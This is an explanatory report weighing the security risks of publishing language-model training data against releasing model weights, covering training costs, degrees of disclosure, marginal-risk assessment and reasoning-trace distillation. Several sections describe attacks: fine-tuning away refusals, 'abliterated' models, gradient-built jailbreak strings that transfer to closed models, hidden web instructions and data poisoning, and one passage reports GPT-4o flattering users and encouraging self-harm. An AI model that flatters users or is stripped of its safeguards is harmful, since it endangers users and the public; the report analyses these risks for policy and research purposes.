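# The Security Risks of Publishing AI Training Data, Compared with Releasing Model Weights

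## What is disclosed when a dataset or a model is published?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. It learns to do this from examples, which together make up its training dataset. These range from web text, used early in training, to exercises that shape the model's behaviour later. Training turns this material into a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. The weights and the code to run them make up the working model.

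A developer can publish a model's training dataset, its weights, both or neither. Public debate about the dangers of openness has mostly concerned weights. When developers cite "security" as a reason to keep datasets private, they rarely name the harm they fear. Judging that reason requires knowing something about what the files contain and what a person could do with them.

### How data becomes a model

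Training usually starts from random numbers. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and feeds the model a stretch of them. At each position the model produces a probability for every token that might come next. The software compares these probabilities with the token that really does come next and computes an average error, the loss:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

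Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to the true token xₜ based on the tokens before it. The software then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers L and takes the next batch. Grammar and facts that nobody programmed in accumulate in the weights because they help with prediction.

The computing needed for training is documented in detail for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe training the 32-billion-weight version on 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, then on smaller and more selective sets. Training took about 56 days, 47 of them for the general stages, on a cluster of 1,024 high-end processors. They estimate the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per processor-hour and excluding the research that led to the recipe. The first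 stage alone used about 170 tokens per weight, so the weights cannot be a copy of the dataset, although models do memorise some passages.

Weights, code and data each let their holders do different things. Someone with the weights has the finished model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that they can run it on private hardware and alter it, while the developer can neither monitor its use nor take the files back. Alterations can include removing the model's refusals. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), which documents an open Swiss model, assumes that users can do this, and the team removed the refusals from its own candidate models and tested them before release. Hardware limits who can run the largest models. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of the processors for running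 DeepSeek v3, a large Chinese model, at about $256,000, though much smaller models run on a personal computer.

Training code shows how the developer filtered and ordered the text and which settings they used to train the model. Others can reuse the code.

Someone who has a dataset can read it, search it and count what is in it. Kapoor and colleagues give two kinds of research that weights alone do not allow: comparing biases in a model with biases in its sources, and checking whether test questions appeared in the training text and inflated the scores. A dataset cannot answer questions or write software, but its holder can use it to train a new model if they supply the computing power.

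### The kinds of training data

Developers use the word "dataset" for several collections that differ in size, origin and content.

Pretraining text is by far the largest part of the training data. It consists mainly of web pages, with books, scientific papers, encyclopaedias and computer code. In Apertus 1.5, a single filtered collection of educational web pages supplied 47.5 percent of the text in the first two stages. Xu and colleagues used only datasets that were already public, so outsiders mostly learn which public text was used and in what proportions. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), by contrast, the chip maker NVIDIA had another model write part of the pretraining material, including 5.4 million summaries of court cases, and then released this new text.

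Instruction examples come next. Each pairs a request with a good answer, and training on them turns a text predictor into an assistant. Apertus 1.5 used 3.7 million text examples. About a quarter covered mathematics and reasoning, and a fifth covered code and tool use. Many of the answers came from other AI models.

Safety examples pair a dangerous or doubtful request with the response the developer wants, often a refusal. Apertus's instruction set had only about 16,000 of them, or 0.4 percent of the total. Xu and colleagues found that the answers in an existing public collection sometimes refused harmless requests and sometimes complied with dangerous ones, so they had one model rewrite the answers and another check them.

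Preference data contains several answers to the same request and a judgement of which is better, and training on it makes the better kind of answer more likely. Preference data can affect a model's caution more than the safety examples do. On a test of requests that look harmful but mostly are not, the smaller Apertus model refused 3.6 percent after the instruction stage and 81.5 percent at the end of training, and most of the rise came during the preference stage. A reader looking for the safety data in a published release would therefore have to check more than one file.

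Finally, reinforcement-learning tasks don't include an example answer for the model to imitate. The model tries a problem, a program checks the result, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Apertus was trained this way on 100,000 mathematics problems, along with coding problems that came with tests. More elaborate tasks, called environments, give the model tools and a simulated workplace. NVIDIA publishes a collection of them. Environments are partly software, so they can't be cleanly classified as either data or code.

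The instruction, safety, preference and reinforcement-learning sets make up the post-training data. They are small compared with the pretraining text, but a larger share of their content is the developer's own work.

### Degrees of disclosure

"Publishing the data" can mean anything from a few pages of description to many terabytes of files.

A data summary describes the kinds and sources of material in general terms. The Apertus team completed the European Commission's template for one. A list of sources is more specific. The same team maintains a spreadsheet that names each dataset and gives its version and licence. Readers of such a list know which datasets to look for and where, but still have to obtain them.

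A dataset index lists web addresses but doesn't include copies of the content at those addresses. Image collections often take this form. When the Apertus team set out to download images from such an index, a few of the addresses were on security blacklists, and repeated requests to them led internet providers to block an outgoing address that the whole Swiss supercomputing centre shared. The filter the team then built rejected fewer than one download in 10,000. An index also goes out of date as pages change and vanish.

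Outsiders can query a searchable corpus without having a copy of it. Solaiman and colleagues cite the search tool for ROOTS, the training corpus of BLOOM, an earlier open model. They also list narrower channels, such as statistics about the data, legal requests by individuals and disclosure in court.

The fullest release is a complete copy of either the pool of cleaned text or the mix prepared from it for training. Ettinger and colleagues published both, with 9 trillion tokens in the pool and about 6 trillion in the mix. The mix reveals more about the model because it also shows how often each source appears.

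One release can combine several of these degrees of disclosure. Apertus 1.5 has a summary, a spreadsheet, image sets published only as addresses, and a full copy of its instruction examples. Releases can also be partial. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the company promised to release "all data for which we hold redistribution rights", more than 10 trillion tokens. The largest model in that family was pretrained on 20 trillion tokens. The published share can't be calculated from these two figures, because developers often repeat good text in training, so the 20 trillion may count some text more than once.

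There is no agreement on how much a developer must disclose for a model to count as "open". *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the paper on the German-English model Soofi S, describes the disagreement. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, accepts training data that a developer documents but cannot share. Stricter European proposals would require that anyone be allowed to redistribute every token. Soofi S, which was trained partly on a commercially licensed German corpus, meets the Open Source Initiative's standard.

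### Which models disclose what

In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), four computer scientists at ETH Zurich, sort models by which of three things the developer publishes: the weights, the data and the "pipeline", meaning the code for preparing data, training and testing, along with its documentation. They count data as open if the developer releases a large portion of it or an index precise enough for others to rebuild most of it. They reject the Open Source Initiative's looser standard. Their classification, as of October 2026, is as follows.

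| What the developer publishes | Examples |
|---|---|
| Nothing | OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini 3 |
| Data, pipeline or both, but not weights | No notable examples |
| Weights only | Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4 |
| Weights and pipeline | ALIA (Spain) |
| Weights and data | Zamba2, SEA-LION v1 (Singapore) |
| Weights, data and pipeline | OLMo, Pythia, Apertus 1.5, Nemotron 3 |

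Models in the bottom row are fully open. Models in every row below the second are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their weights, whether or not their data is published. Deciding which models belong in the bottom row takes some judgement, because Zingg and colleagues set no percentage for a "large portion". Nemotron 3, for example, is there although NVIDIA withholds text it has no right to pass on.

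The second row matters most for assessing risk. Zingg and colleagues found no notable model whose developer publishes the data but keeps the weights private. This is probably because a company selling access to a closed model has little to gain from showing its sources and takes on legal risk if it does. Researchers can study many models released with weights but no data, but they have no notable example of the reverse. If someone attacks a fully open model, it is therefore hard to tell whether the data helped or the weights were enough.

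Datasets that circulate on their own fill part of this gap, because they can show what people do with training text once they have it. The Pile, a public text collection of about 1.3 terabytes, has supplied training data for many later models, including Meta's first LLaMA. Such datasets provide much less evidence about what an attacker would gain from learning exactly what went into a particular closed model, so that evidence has to come from experiments and argument.

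### Security, privacy, copyright and trade secrets

Developers keep data private for several reasons, and their public statements tend not to distinguish between them. In 2023, OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it declined to describe GPT-4's training data. Solaiman and colleagues list trade secrets, intellectual property, personal information and national security as separate reasons to withhold a dataset.

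Security risk beyond privacy means harm through misuse, attack or sabotage:

- Misuse is using the published material, or a model built from it, to hurt other people, for example by learning to make a weapon.
- Attack is making a finished model act against the wishes of its developer or users. One form is the jailbreak, a request worded to get past the model's refusals. Another is hiding instructions in a web page that the model will read.
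- Sabotage is corrupting a model while it is still in the making, for example by planting text that will end up in its training data.

Zingg and colleagues instead classify threats by who carries them out: a person who sends inputs to a finished model, an outsider who plants material in the training data, a disloyal employee or a dishonest developer. Disclosure can also improve security against dishonest developers, who would have to hide any tampering from everyone who inspects the published data.

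Publishing a dataset of web text also creates a serious privacy risk. The text contains names, addresses, medical details and private correspondence, and anyone with a full copy can search it for a particular person. Some of this risk remains even if the dataset is kept private, because researchers have recovered training text from closed models just by prompting them.

Copyright liability and the loss of trade secrets give developers strong reasons not to publish, but neither endangers the public the way a weapon or a hijacked system does. A published dataset makes it easy for an author or publisher to prove that a developer used their work, and Zingg and colleagues report that fear of lawsuits has already led developers to publish less. A company that loses a trade secret loses its lead over competitors.

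Some published material raises security concerns as well as privacy or commercial ones. A working password in a scraped file may belong to a private person, but exposing it is a security harm if a stranger can use it to break into a computer system. A trade secret that helps a competitor build a strong model may also help someone who wants that model for an attack.

The new harms that publishing a dataset would enable depend on what attackers already have. Kapoor and colleagues use the term marginal risk for what a release adds to this starting point. Much pretraining text is already on the open web, and attackers already have the weights of an open-weight model. If the model is closed, outsiders have only its answers to work with, so publishing the same dataset could add more risk.

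## Why is publishing data thought to be safer than publishing weights?

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked the public how risky it was to let anyone download the weights of powerful models, and whether the risks change when the training data is available too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, replied that releasing training datasets is "usually a net positive from a risk perspective", because knowing what went into a model helps outsiders find its weaknesses. The only difficulties it raised in that answer were intellectual property and privacy. Hugging Face isn't neutral, because its business depends on people sharing such files.

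Few others have stated this view so plainly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by experts from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes at length how people can misuse open weights. It mentions only "additional benefits", such as a better understanding of the model, when developers also share training data. The lack of any mention of risks from sharing data is weak evidence that doing so is safe, since the chapter is about weights.

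The closest thing to a direct comparison is in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), which argues that some future models will be too dangerous to release. Its appendix lists what people can do with each part of a model. Anyone who has the trained weights and the architecture (the code that specifies the model's structure) can run or adapt the model "with very low computing costs". Someone with only the training data can study what the model learned from, but would also need the architecture and training code to train a model.

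### The argument

None of these writers sets out the whole case for treating data as the safer release. Assembled from their work and from the wider debate about weights, it has six premises:

1. Weights are a finished model, which anyone with suitable hardware can use at once.
2. People who hold the weights can cheaply train away the model's safeguards.
3. Weights allow white-box attacks, which exploit a view of the model's internal workings.
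4. Nobody can recall weights after releasing them.
5. A dataset is not a working model.
6. Much of what is in a dataset was already public.

Publishing data is thought to add little security risk compared with publishing weights. That doesn't establish how dangerous it is in absolute terms, since publishing data could be far safer than publishing weights and still do serious harm.

### What weights allow

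Weights need software to run them, but Seger and colleagues point out that programmers can easily write it or have a chatbot write it. Weight files are also easy to share. When Meta gave selected researchers access to its first LLaMA model in 2023, someone leaked the weights about a week later.

Anyone who downloads the best open weights gets a model close to the most advanced ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed models by six months to a year. The paper also reports that OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. The model scored just 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on questions about practical know-how in hazardous biology.

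#### Removing safeguards

Developers of closed models use programs to check users' requests and the models' answers. Someone who downloads a model can run it without these programs. Seger and colleagues report that deleting a single line of code disabled the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

Refusals are harder to remove because they are part of the weights. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of new examples. Refusal training made refusals more probable, and fine-tuning can make them less probable again. A small set is enough because the model already acquired most of its knowledge in pretraining, and refusal training mainly changed how it responds to requests.

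*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the main experiments on what it takes to remove a model's safeguards. One team undid the safety training of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. Another team needed only roughly a hundred examples to undo a model's safety training. A third found that fine-tuning on harmless material can weaken a model's refusals by accident. The $200 figure is for a 2023 model, so it isn't a current price, but many people now appear to pay nothing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and many of these are free to download.

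*Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, presents the pilot of a benchmark that measures how readily AI models help with terrorist purposes. The pilot found an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models that someone has altered to stop them refusing requests.

Closed models have a milder form of this weakness. *MAIAM* cites a team that removed a closed model's protections through the developer's own fine-tuning service. But the developer can inspect the examples that customers submit and can shut the service down.

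Removing a model's refusals also exposes only capabilities the model already has. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it for harmful uses and reported that the altered versions stayed below the company's threshold for high capability, according to Bengio and colleagues. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) ranks careful selection of training data among the best available ways to keep a model benign after others modify it. The danger of open weights therefore depends partly on the data used to train them, whether or not anyone publishes that data.

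#### White-box attacks

An attacker who sees only a model's answers has to try one wording after another, and every attempt passes through the developer's servers, where the developer may notice it. An attacker with the weights can calculate a gradient, which shows how changes to a request would raise or lower the probability of a forbidden answer. Software can use the gradient to improve the request automatically, on a private machine, for as long as the attacker likes.

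Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to generate strings of characters that, when added to a harmful request, made the models comply. The method also worked against GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights were private. So one developer's open weights can expose weaknesses in another's closed model. It is less clear how much this matters, because attackers often succeed without weights. Zingg and colleagues conclude that greater openness probably makes attacks more successful or cheaper, with weights contributing the most.

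#### No recall and no monitoring

Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but existing copies keep working.

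Software companies face a similar problem when customers ignore updates, but Zingg and colleagues explain that the two cases differ in who is harmed. People who don't update a web browser mostly endanger themselves, so they have a reason to install the fix. But someone who wants a model's help with a weapon has every reason to keep the vulnerable version, and the potential victims can do nothing about it.

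### How far the argument holds for data

The strongest part of the argument, at least for pretraining text, is that a dataset is not a working model. Turning trillions of tokens into a capable model takes skilled staff and millions of dollars of computing.

The argument that publishing data is safer than publishing weights is much weaker for small, specialised datasets, because anyone can now download a capable model and fine-tune it on them. Seger and colleagues point out that it is harder to give a model new dangerous abilities than to strip out a filter, partly because someone has to assemble suitable examples. Publishing those examples removes that obstacle. Hugging Face made an exception for this case in its reply to the NTIA, noting that fine-tuning a model for harm "still requires collating datasets of harmful uses" and recommending limits on access to them. However, research cited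 by Zingg and colleagues found that a model's initial training limits how far fine-tuning can raise its abilities.

People can cheaply remove a model's safeguards once its weights are published. A dataset has no such safeguards because it can't refuse a request, so anyone who searches it can find whatever the developer left in. Published post-training data might help people remove a model's refusals, since preference data can include the answers a developer wanted to discourage. It would probably help only a little, because roughly a hundred examples can be enough to remove refusals and many models without them are already free to download.

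White-box attacks need a model's weights, because attackers can't calculate its gradients from the training text alone. Knowing the training data may still help them decide what to try.

#### Data cannot be recalled either

Training data, like model weights, can't be recalled once people have downloaded a full copy, and the publisher can't see what they search for in it. If the publisher later finds something dangerous in the data and issues a cleaned version, anyone looking for the dangerous part will keep the old version and can compare the two to find what was removed.

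Whether people can still get published data later depends partly on how it was released. If a dataset is released as an index, the material it points to can disappear, and Zingg and colleagues cite the books portion of RedPajama, a public training collection, as an example. New users then can't get the material, but anyone who downloaded it earlier can keep it. With a hosted search tool, the publisher has more control because it can log searches, block users or close the service.

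Being unable to recall a file makes any harm in it harder to stop, but hardly matters if the file is a harmless corpus.

#### Not all of it was public

The claim that the data was already public is true of some releases, such as Apertus 1.5, for which Xu and colleagues used only public datasets. But the team published its instruction examples as a single mixture, which saves others the work of assembling it.

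The claim fails, to different degrees, for three kinds of data:

- **Curated data.** Every page in a filtered corpus may once have been on the open web, but the selection was not. Developers spend heavily on separating useful text from junk. A selection built for chemistry or computer security would spare its readers that search. A stored corpus can also preserve pages that their owners have since deleted, so "was public" does not always mean "is public".
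- **Synthetic data.** Text that a model writes for training has never been on the web. NVIDIA's millions of machine-written summaries of court cases are one example, although the judgments behind them may be public. The contents of synthetic data also depend on the model that wrote it. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that a model trained on another model's output can inherit its traits, including undesirable ones.
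- **Licensed and commissioned data.** Publishers sell access to archives, and companies pay specialists to write examples. Outsiders can't get this material for free. But its owners rarely agree to let a developer publish it, so the premise is false for this data without adding much practical risk.

The data that was least available before publication is often post-training data, which is also small enough for one person to fine-tune a model on. The two premises about data are therefore weakest for these files and strongest for ordinary web text.

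### Estimating marginal risk

For one kind of misuse, the marginal risk of a release is a difference:

marginal risk = R(with the release) − R(without the release)

R is the expected harm. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing the difference, adapted from threat modelling, in which computer-security specialists work out who might attack a system and how. They designed the steps for open weights, but the steps work for data too.

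Suppose a company sells access to a model and keeps the weights private, but publishes its full pretraining corpus. The corpus is ten trillion tokens of web pages that the company's own software collected over five years. The six steps would go as follows.

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the misuse, the people who might attempt it and their resources. "Security" is too vague. A usable answer would be that a criminal with an ordinary computer and a few hard drives searches the corpus for passwords that people posted by mistake, then uses them to break into company systems.
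2. **Describe the existing risk.** The criminal can already look for passwords with search engines, on code-sharing sites and in public archives of the web. The analyst estimates how many usable ones turn up that way.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Some online services scan for exposed passwords and cancel them. Others ask for a second proof of identity, which makes a stolen password less useful.
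4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** The corpus could add pages that have since disappeared from the web, and it puts everything in one place. An analyst could extract the passwords, discard those that also appear in public archives and ask the affected services how many of the rest still work. That number matters much more than the total.
5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk.** The company can remove passwords before publication. If it misses some, their owners can change them. The file can't be recalled, but this particular harm can be reversed.
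6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The scan may overlook unusual formats. The estimate also assumes that public archives stay available and that searching ten trillion tokens stays laborious, which better AI tools could change.

In this invented case, the marginal risk is probably small if the company scans the corpus well, and could be considerable if it doesn't scan at all. If the company had taken its pages from a public archive, the criminal could have found the same passwords there, and the release would add little beyond convenience. If the threat were a rival firm that wanted to train its own model, the passwords would be irrelevant and the analyst would have to redo the assessment from the first step.

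Kapoor and colleagues show how much such details matter for weights. In early 2024 they judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They found considerable added risk for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these easy for non-experts to produce. Nobody can recall released weights in either case, so irreversibility alone did not determine the added risk. They expected such judgements to change as models improved, and the one about software flaws is now almost three years old.

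They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. On their own, those six studies could not show that open models had increased the danger, though this did not make them wrong. Citing "security" without explanation as a reason to withhold data is even weaker evidence of danger, because it does not complete the first step.

The method can miss risk that builds up across releases, which matters particularly for data. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can accumulate over many releases, even if each looks acceptable. If ten releases in a row each raised a risk by 5 percent, the total would rise by about 63 percent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Every published corpus also becomes part of the public material against which people judge the next one, so each developer in a series could truthfully say that they had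 added little risk.

The six steps also leave out the benefits of a release, and they can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of, so a finding of low marginal risk is not enough to decide whether to publish.

### Security concerns without a named harm

Some writers suggest that publishing data could be a security problem. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) want outside auditors to have access to training datasets, but caution that unrestricted access might break the law, for instance by reproducing copyrighted text, or "otherwise raise security concerns".

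They don't say what those concerns are. The passage goes on to discuss unclear copyright law, the cost of collecting data, leaks of intellectual property and the embarrassment of developers who knowingly trained on illegally collected material. The research they propose in response is about privacy. Later, when discussing how to prove which data a model learned from, they say that showing an inspector the data, weights and code may create "IP and security concerns", again without an example. Their overview of open problems lists only one under both data and security, which is how to stop people from extracting training data from a model. That problem is about keeping private data private, and does not explain what harm would follow if a developer chose to publish the data.

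They are much more specific about access to models. They describe attackers who train an imitation of a closed model and use it to prepare attacks on the original, customers who remove safeguards through a fine-tuning service, and outsiders who work out details of a model's design from the probabilities it assigns to words. The contrast may reflect how much more research there is on attacks against models. It doesn't show that data is harmless, but it does mean that when someone cites "security concerns" about a dataset, others can't check the claim.

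Five possible harms are specific enough to test:

- **Rebuilding the model.** Someone uses the published data to train a comparable model, without the original developer's safeguards.
- **Attacking the model.** Someone uses knowledge of the training data to get past a finished model's refusals or to take control of what it does for other users.
- **Poisoning later models.** Someone learns which sources developers rely on, or how a public dataset reaches them, and plants material that will corrupt future models.
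- **Hazardous knowledge.** The dataset gathers technical text that helps someone make a weapon, either by reading it or by training a model on it.
- **Dangerous items inside the data.** The files contain things that do damage by themselves, such as working passwords, illegal images or malicious code.

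## How far does published data help someone rebuild a model?

For very simple models, publishing the training data amounts to publishing the weights. Ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line to points, is an example. In its smallest form the model has one weight, w, and predicts y = w·x. The method picks the w that minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights:

Σ(y − w·x)² + λw²

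A little calculus gives the answer directly:

w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ)

Suppose the data is two points, (1, 2) and (2, 3), and the penalty λ is 1. Then w = (2 + 6) / (1 + 4 + 1) = 8/6, or about 1.33. Anyone who has the two points and the method can calculate the same number by hand, so keeping w secret would serve no purpose.

Someone rebuilding the model needs the training method as well as the data points. If they left out the penalty, they would get a weight of 8/5 instead of 8/6. They also couldn't work out the data from the weight, because many datasets lead to the same weight. For example, a single point at (1, 8/3) also gives 8/6.

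Someone who has a large language model's training data would still find it hard to reproduce the model's weights, because training is expensive, takes skill and involves randomness.

### The cost of training

Engineers estimate the arithmetic in a training run with a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model makes its prediction using about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens of text therefore takes 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.15 × 10²⁴ operations.

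Nvidia's H100, a common processor for this work, can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the precision normally used in training, but much of that capacity goes unused while data moves between processors. At 40 percent utilisation, the run takes about 2.9 × 10⁹ processor-seconds, or roughly 800,000 H100-hours. At $2 an hour, the run costs $1.6 million.

The larger Olmo 3 model is almost exactly this size, so the formula can be checked against its records. Ettinger and colleagues report 41 percent utilisation, with each processor handling 1,960 tokens a second. At that speed, the 5.5 trillion tokens of the first stage would take 780,000 hours. The stage actually took about 977,000 because of crashes and other engineering problems. Later stages, post-training and testing brought the total to 1.376 million hours, which Ettinger and colleagues used to calculate their figure of $2.75 million.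 The formula gives a little under 60 percent of that.

The formula also underestimates the processor time for other models. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists about 6 million processor-hours for the first 70-billion-weight Apertus model, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 4.4 million.

The price of $2 an hour is also out of date. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, a one-year H100 contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 an index of actual deals was at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53. The table shows how much difference the change in price makes.

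| Task | H100-hours | At $2.00 | At $2.74 | At $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, by the formula | 809,000 | $1.6 million | $2.2 million | $2.9 million |
| Training Olmo 3 32B, as recorded | 1,376,000 | $2.8 million | $3.8 million | $4.9 million |
| Running the finished model for a day | 24 | $48 | $66 | $85 |

The last row assumes that the model runs on one H100. Stored at two bytes each, its 32 billion weights take up 64 gigabytes, which fits in the H100's memory, and compressed versions run on a good gaming computer. The finished weights are free to download, and the model card for *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), lists a permissive licence. The training run costs as much as renting one H100 continuously for about 157 years.

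Money may not be enough to get the processors. The Olmo team used 1,024 processors, but in early 2026 SemiAnalysis found it hard to rent even 64 H100s or similar chips, and half the providers it asked had sold out.

The larger the model, the more it costs to turn the published data into weights. Training a model with ten times as many weights on ten times as many tokens takes a hundred times as much arithmetic, which brings the formula's estimate to about $220 million. A model with one billion weights and 100 billion tokens would cost around $1,200. Anyone with the data and a working recipe can rebuild a model of that size, much as in ridge regression, but it is unlikely to be much use to an attacker.

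### Skill and randomness

Ettinger and colleagues developed their recipe on models with 7 billion weights or fewer before applying it to the larger one. The $2.75 million does not include the cost of this earlier work. They published the recipe, code and training logs so that others can skip that work. If a developer released only the data, someone rebuilding the model would have to repeat much of it.

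Even with a good recipe, some steps involve trial and error. For the first stage of post-training, the Olmo team tried four learning rates (settings for how far each update moves the weights), running each on 256 processors for 36 hours. Preference training ran over several days because the cluster was unstable, and the team lost at least another day during reinforcement learning. A team without experience would probably lose more time.

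Two training runs on the same data end with different weights because the starting weights are random, the order of the text varies, and processors round their arithmetic slightly differently. The resulting models tend to have similar abilities, though. *OLMo* (2024), the paper on the first model in the series, describes two runs on processors from different manufacturers that performed almost identically after two trillion tokens. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues ran one 100-billion-token stage twice, and the two models scored 66.8 and 65.4 in mathematics, and 38.4 and 39.3 in programming.

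Randomness in training makes almost no difference to someone who just wants a capable model, but someone who needs the original weights, for instance to calculate an attack on that particular model, will get only an approximation of them.

### What missing data cost in 2022

One study has tried to measure how much a lack of data slows down someone rebuilding a model. In 2022 the researcher Ben Cottier studied how other developers caught up with GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in detail in 2020 but not released. One of them was EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to replicate GPT-3 and published GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. Cottier estimated that the lack of a large enough dataset, and of code to process raw text into one, delayed that model by about four weeks. He thought EleutherAI would have saved about two months if OpenAI had published its training code.

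Cottier estimated both figures from evidence the project had left. EleutherAI had built its own dataset, the Pile, and removing duplicates alone had taken several days. He guessed that the whole job took at least ten times as long. For the code, he looked at the project's public repository, where work had gone on for more than a year. Since the aim was to copy GPT-3, he judged that having the original code would have saved the volunteers more than a month. Most of them worked far less than full-time, so the work took longer than it would have with full-time staff. He estimated that published code would have saved Meta, which had a large paid staff, only two weeks.

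These are one person's informed guesses, with wide ranges. He was 90 percent confident that the data delay was between one and ten weeks, and that the code would have saved between one and six months.

EleutherAI had to collect and clean its own text, but a builder in 2026 can download Olmo 3's pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens and the code to train on it. Publishing another general web corpus would therefore save very little time. The longer delay for code in 2022 reflects what was scarce then. Processors are scarce now, but general text and training code are not.

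A corpus that was clearly better than the public ones could still help, because it would produce a more capable model from the same amount of computing. Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight base model scored 61.9 in mathematics, against 39.7 for the 70-billion-weight Apertus, which was trained with more than five times as much computation. The two recipes differ in other ways, but Ettinger and colleagues credit most of Olmo 3's improvement over the previous Olmo generation to a greater share of science, mathematics and code in the data.

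Much of the gain came late in training, from little text. The 100-billion-token stage, which was run twice, used selected and partly machine-written material. It made up less than 2 percent of the tokens used up to that point but raised the mathematics score from 48.4 to about 66. By the formula, a stage of that size costs around $37,000 at current prices. Someone who starts from a downloaded open-weight model could try the same stage without paying for the earlier training on trillions of tokens.

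### Reasoning traces

Reasoning traces are another small but valuable kind of training data. A trace is the working a model writes out before it answers. In a form of distillation, builders collect traces from a strong model, the teacher, and train a weaker one, the student, to reproduce them. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the teacher produces several samples for each problem, each with reasoning and an answer. After some selection or editing, the student trains on this text with the same next-token loss as in pretraining. The student's builder doesn't need the teacher's weights, or even access to the teacher if the traces are already published.

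In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to find which reasoning traces make the best training data. Their final dataset has 1.2 million traces, all generated by QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Fine-tuning a general-purpose model with 7 billion weights on this dataset raised its average score on twelve tests of mathematics, programming and science from 24.0 to 55.3. Its score on the 2025 edition of AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school students, rose from 8 to 53 percent.

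Writing the traces took 22,000 H100-hours, which would cost about $60,000 today. Anyone who downloads the set avoids spending that $60,000 and running any of the experiments. They would still have to train the model, which took 25,000 hours on the older A100 processor and would cost less than $70,000 even at the H100's hourly price. The premise that published data was already public does not hold for this set, and the web is no substitute for it. When Guha and colleagues trained a classifier to search a large web corpus for similar text, its closest matches looked nothing like the traces. One match was a worked answer from an algebra textbook.

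Other developers reuse published training data. About 42 percent of the 2.25 million reasoning examples for Olmo 3's larger model use questions from the OpenThoughts set, and Ettinger and colleagues kept that set's mathematics traces wherever they were complete.

Much smaller sets can also have a large effect. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) cites two studies in which about 1,000 good traces sharply improved a student model's performance in mathematics. One person could cheaply fine-tune a model on that many examples.

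A trace contains a worked solution that someone else has already paid to compute, but the problem sets used in reinforcement learning have no worked solutions, so each builder has to pay for the computing needed to find them. After releasing Olmo 3, the team continued reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 processors, and the model's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 72.5 to 78.1 percent. That run would cost about $310,000 at current prices, and publishing the problems doesn't reduce the cost for anyone else.

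#### How much ability the traces carry

Some of the improvement may come from ability the student already had. If 1,000 examples are enough, they can hardly be teaching much mathematics, and may mostly be getting the student to use what it learned in pretraining. But *NaturalThoughts* argues that a teacher's traces can add new ways of reasoning, which reinforcement learning alone doesn't seem to do. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) proposes a way to distinguish new reasoning from existing ability, by comparing the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to a sentence. The distinction affects the marginal risk, because if traces mostly draw out latent ability, many different sets will work and withholding one of them achieves little.

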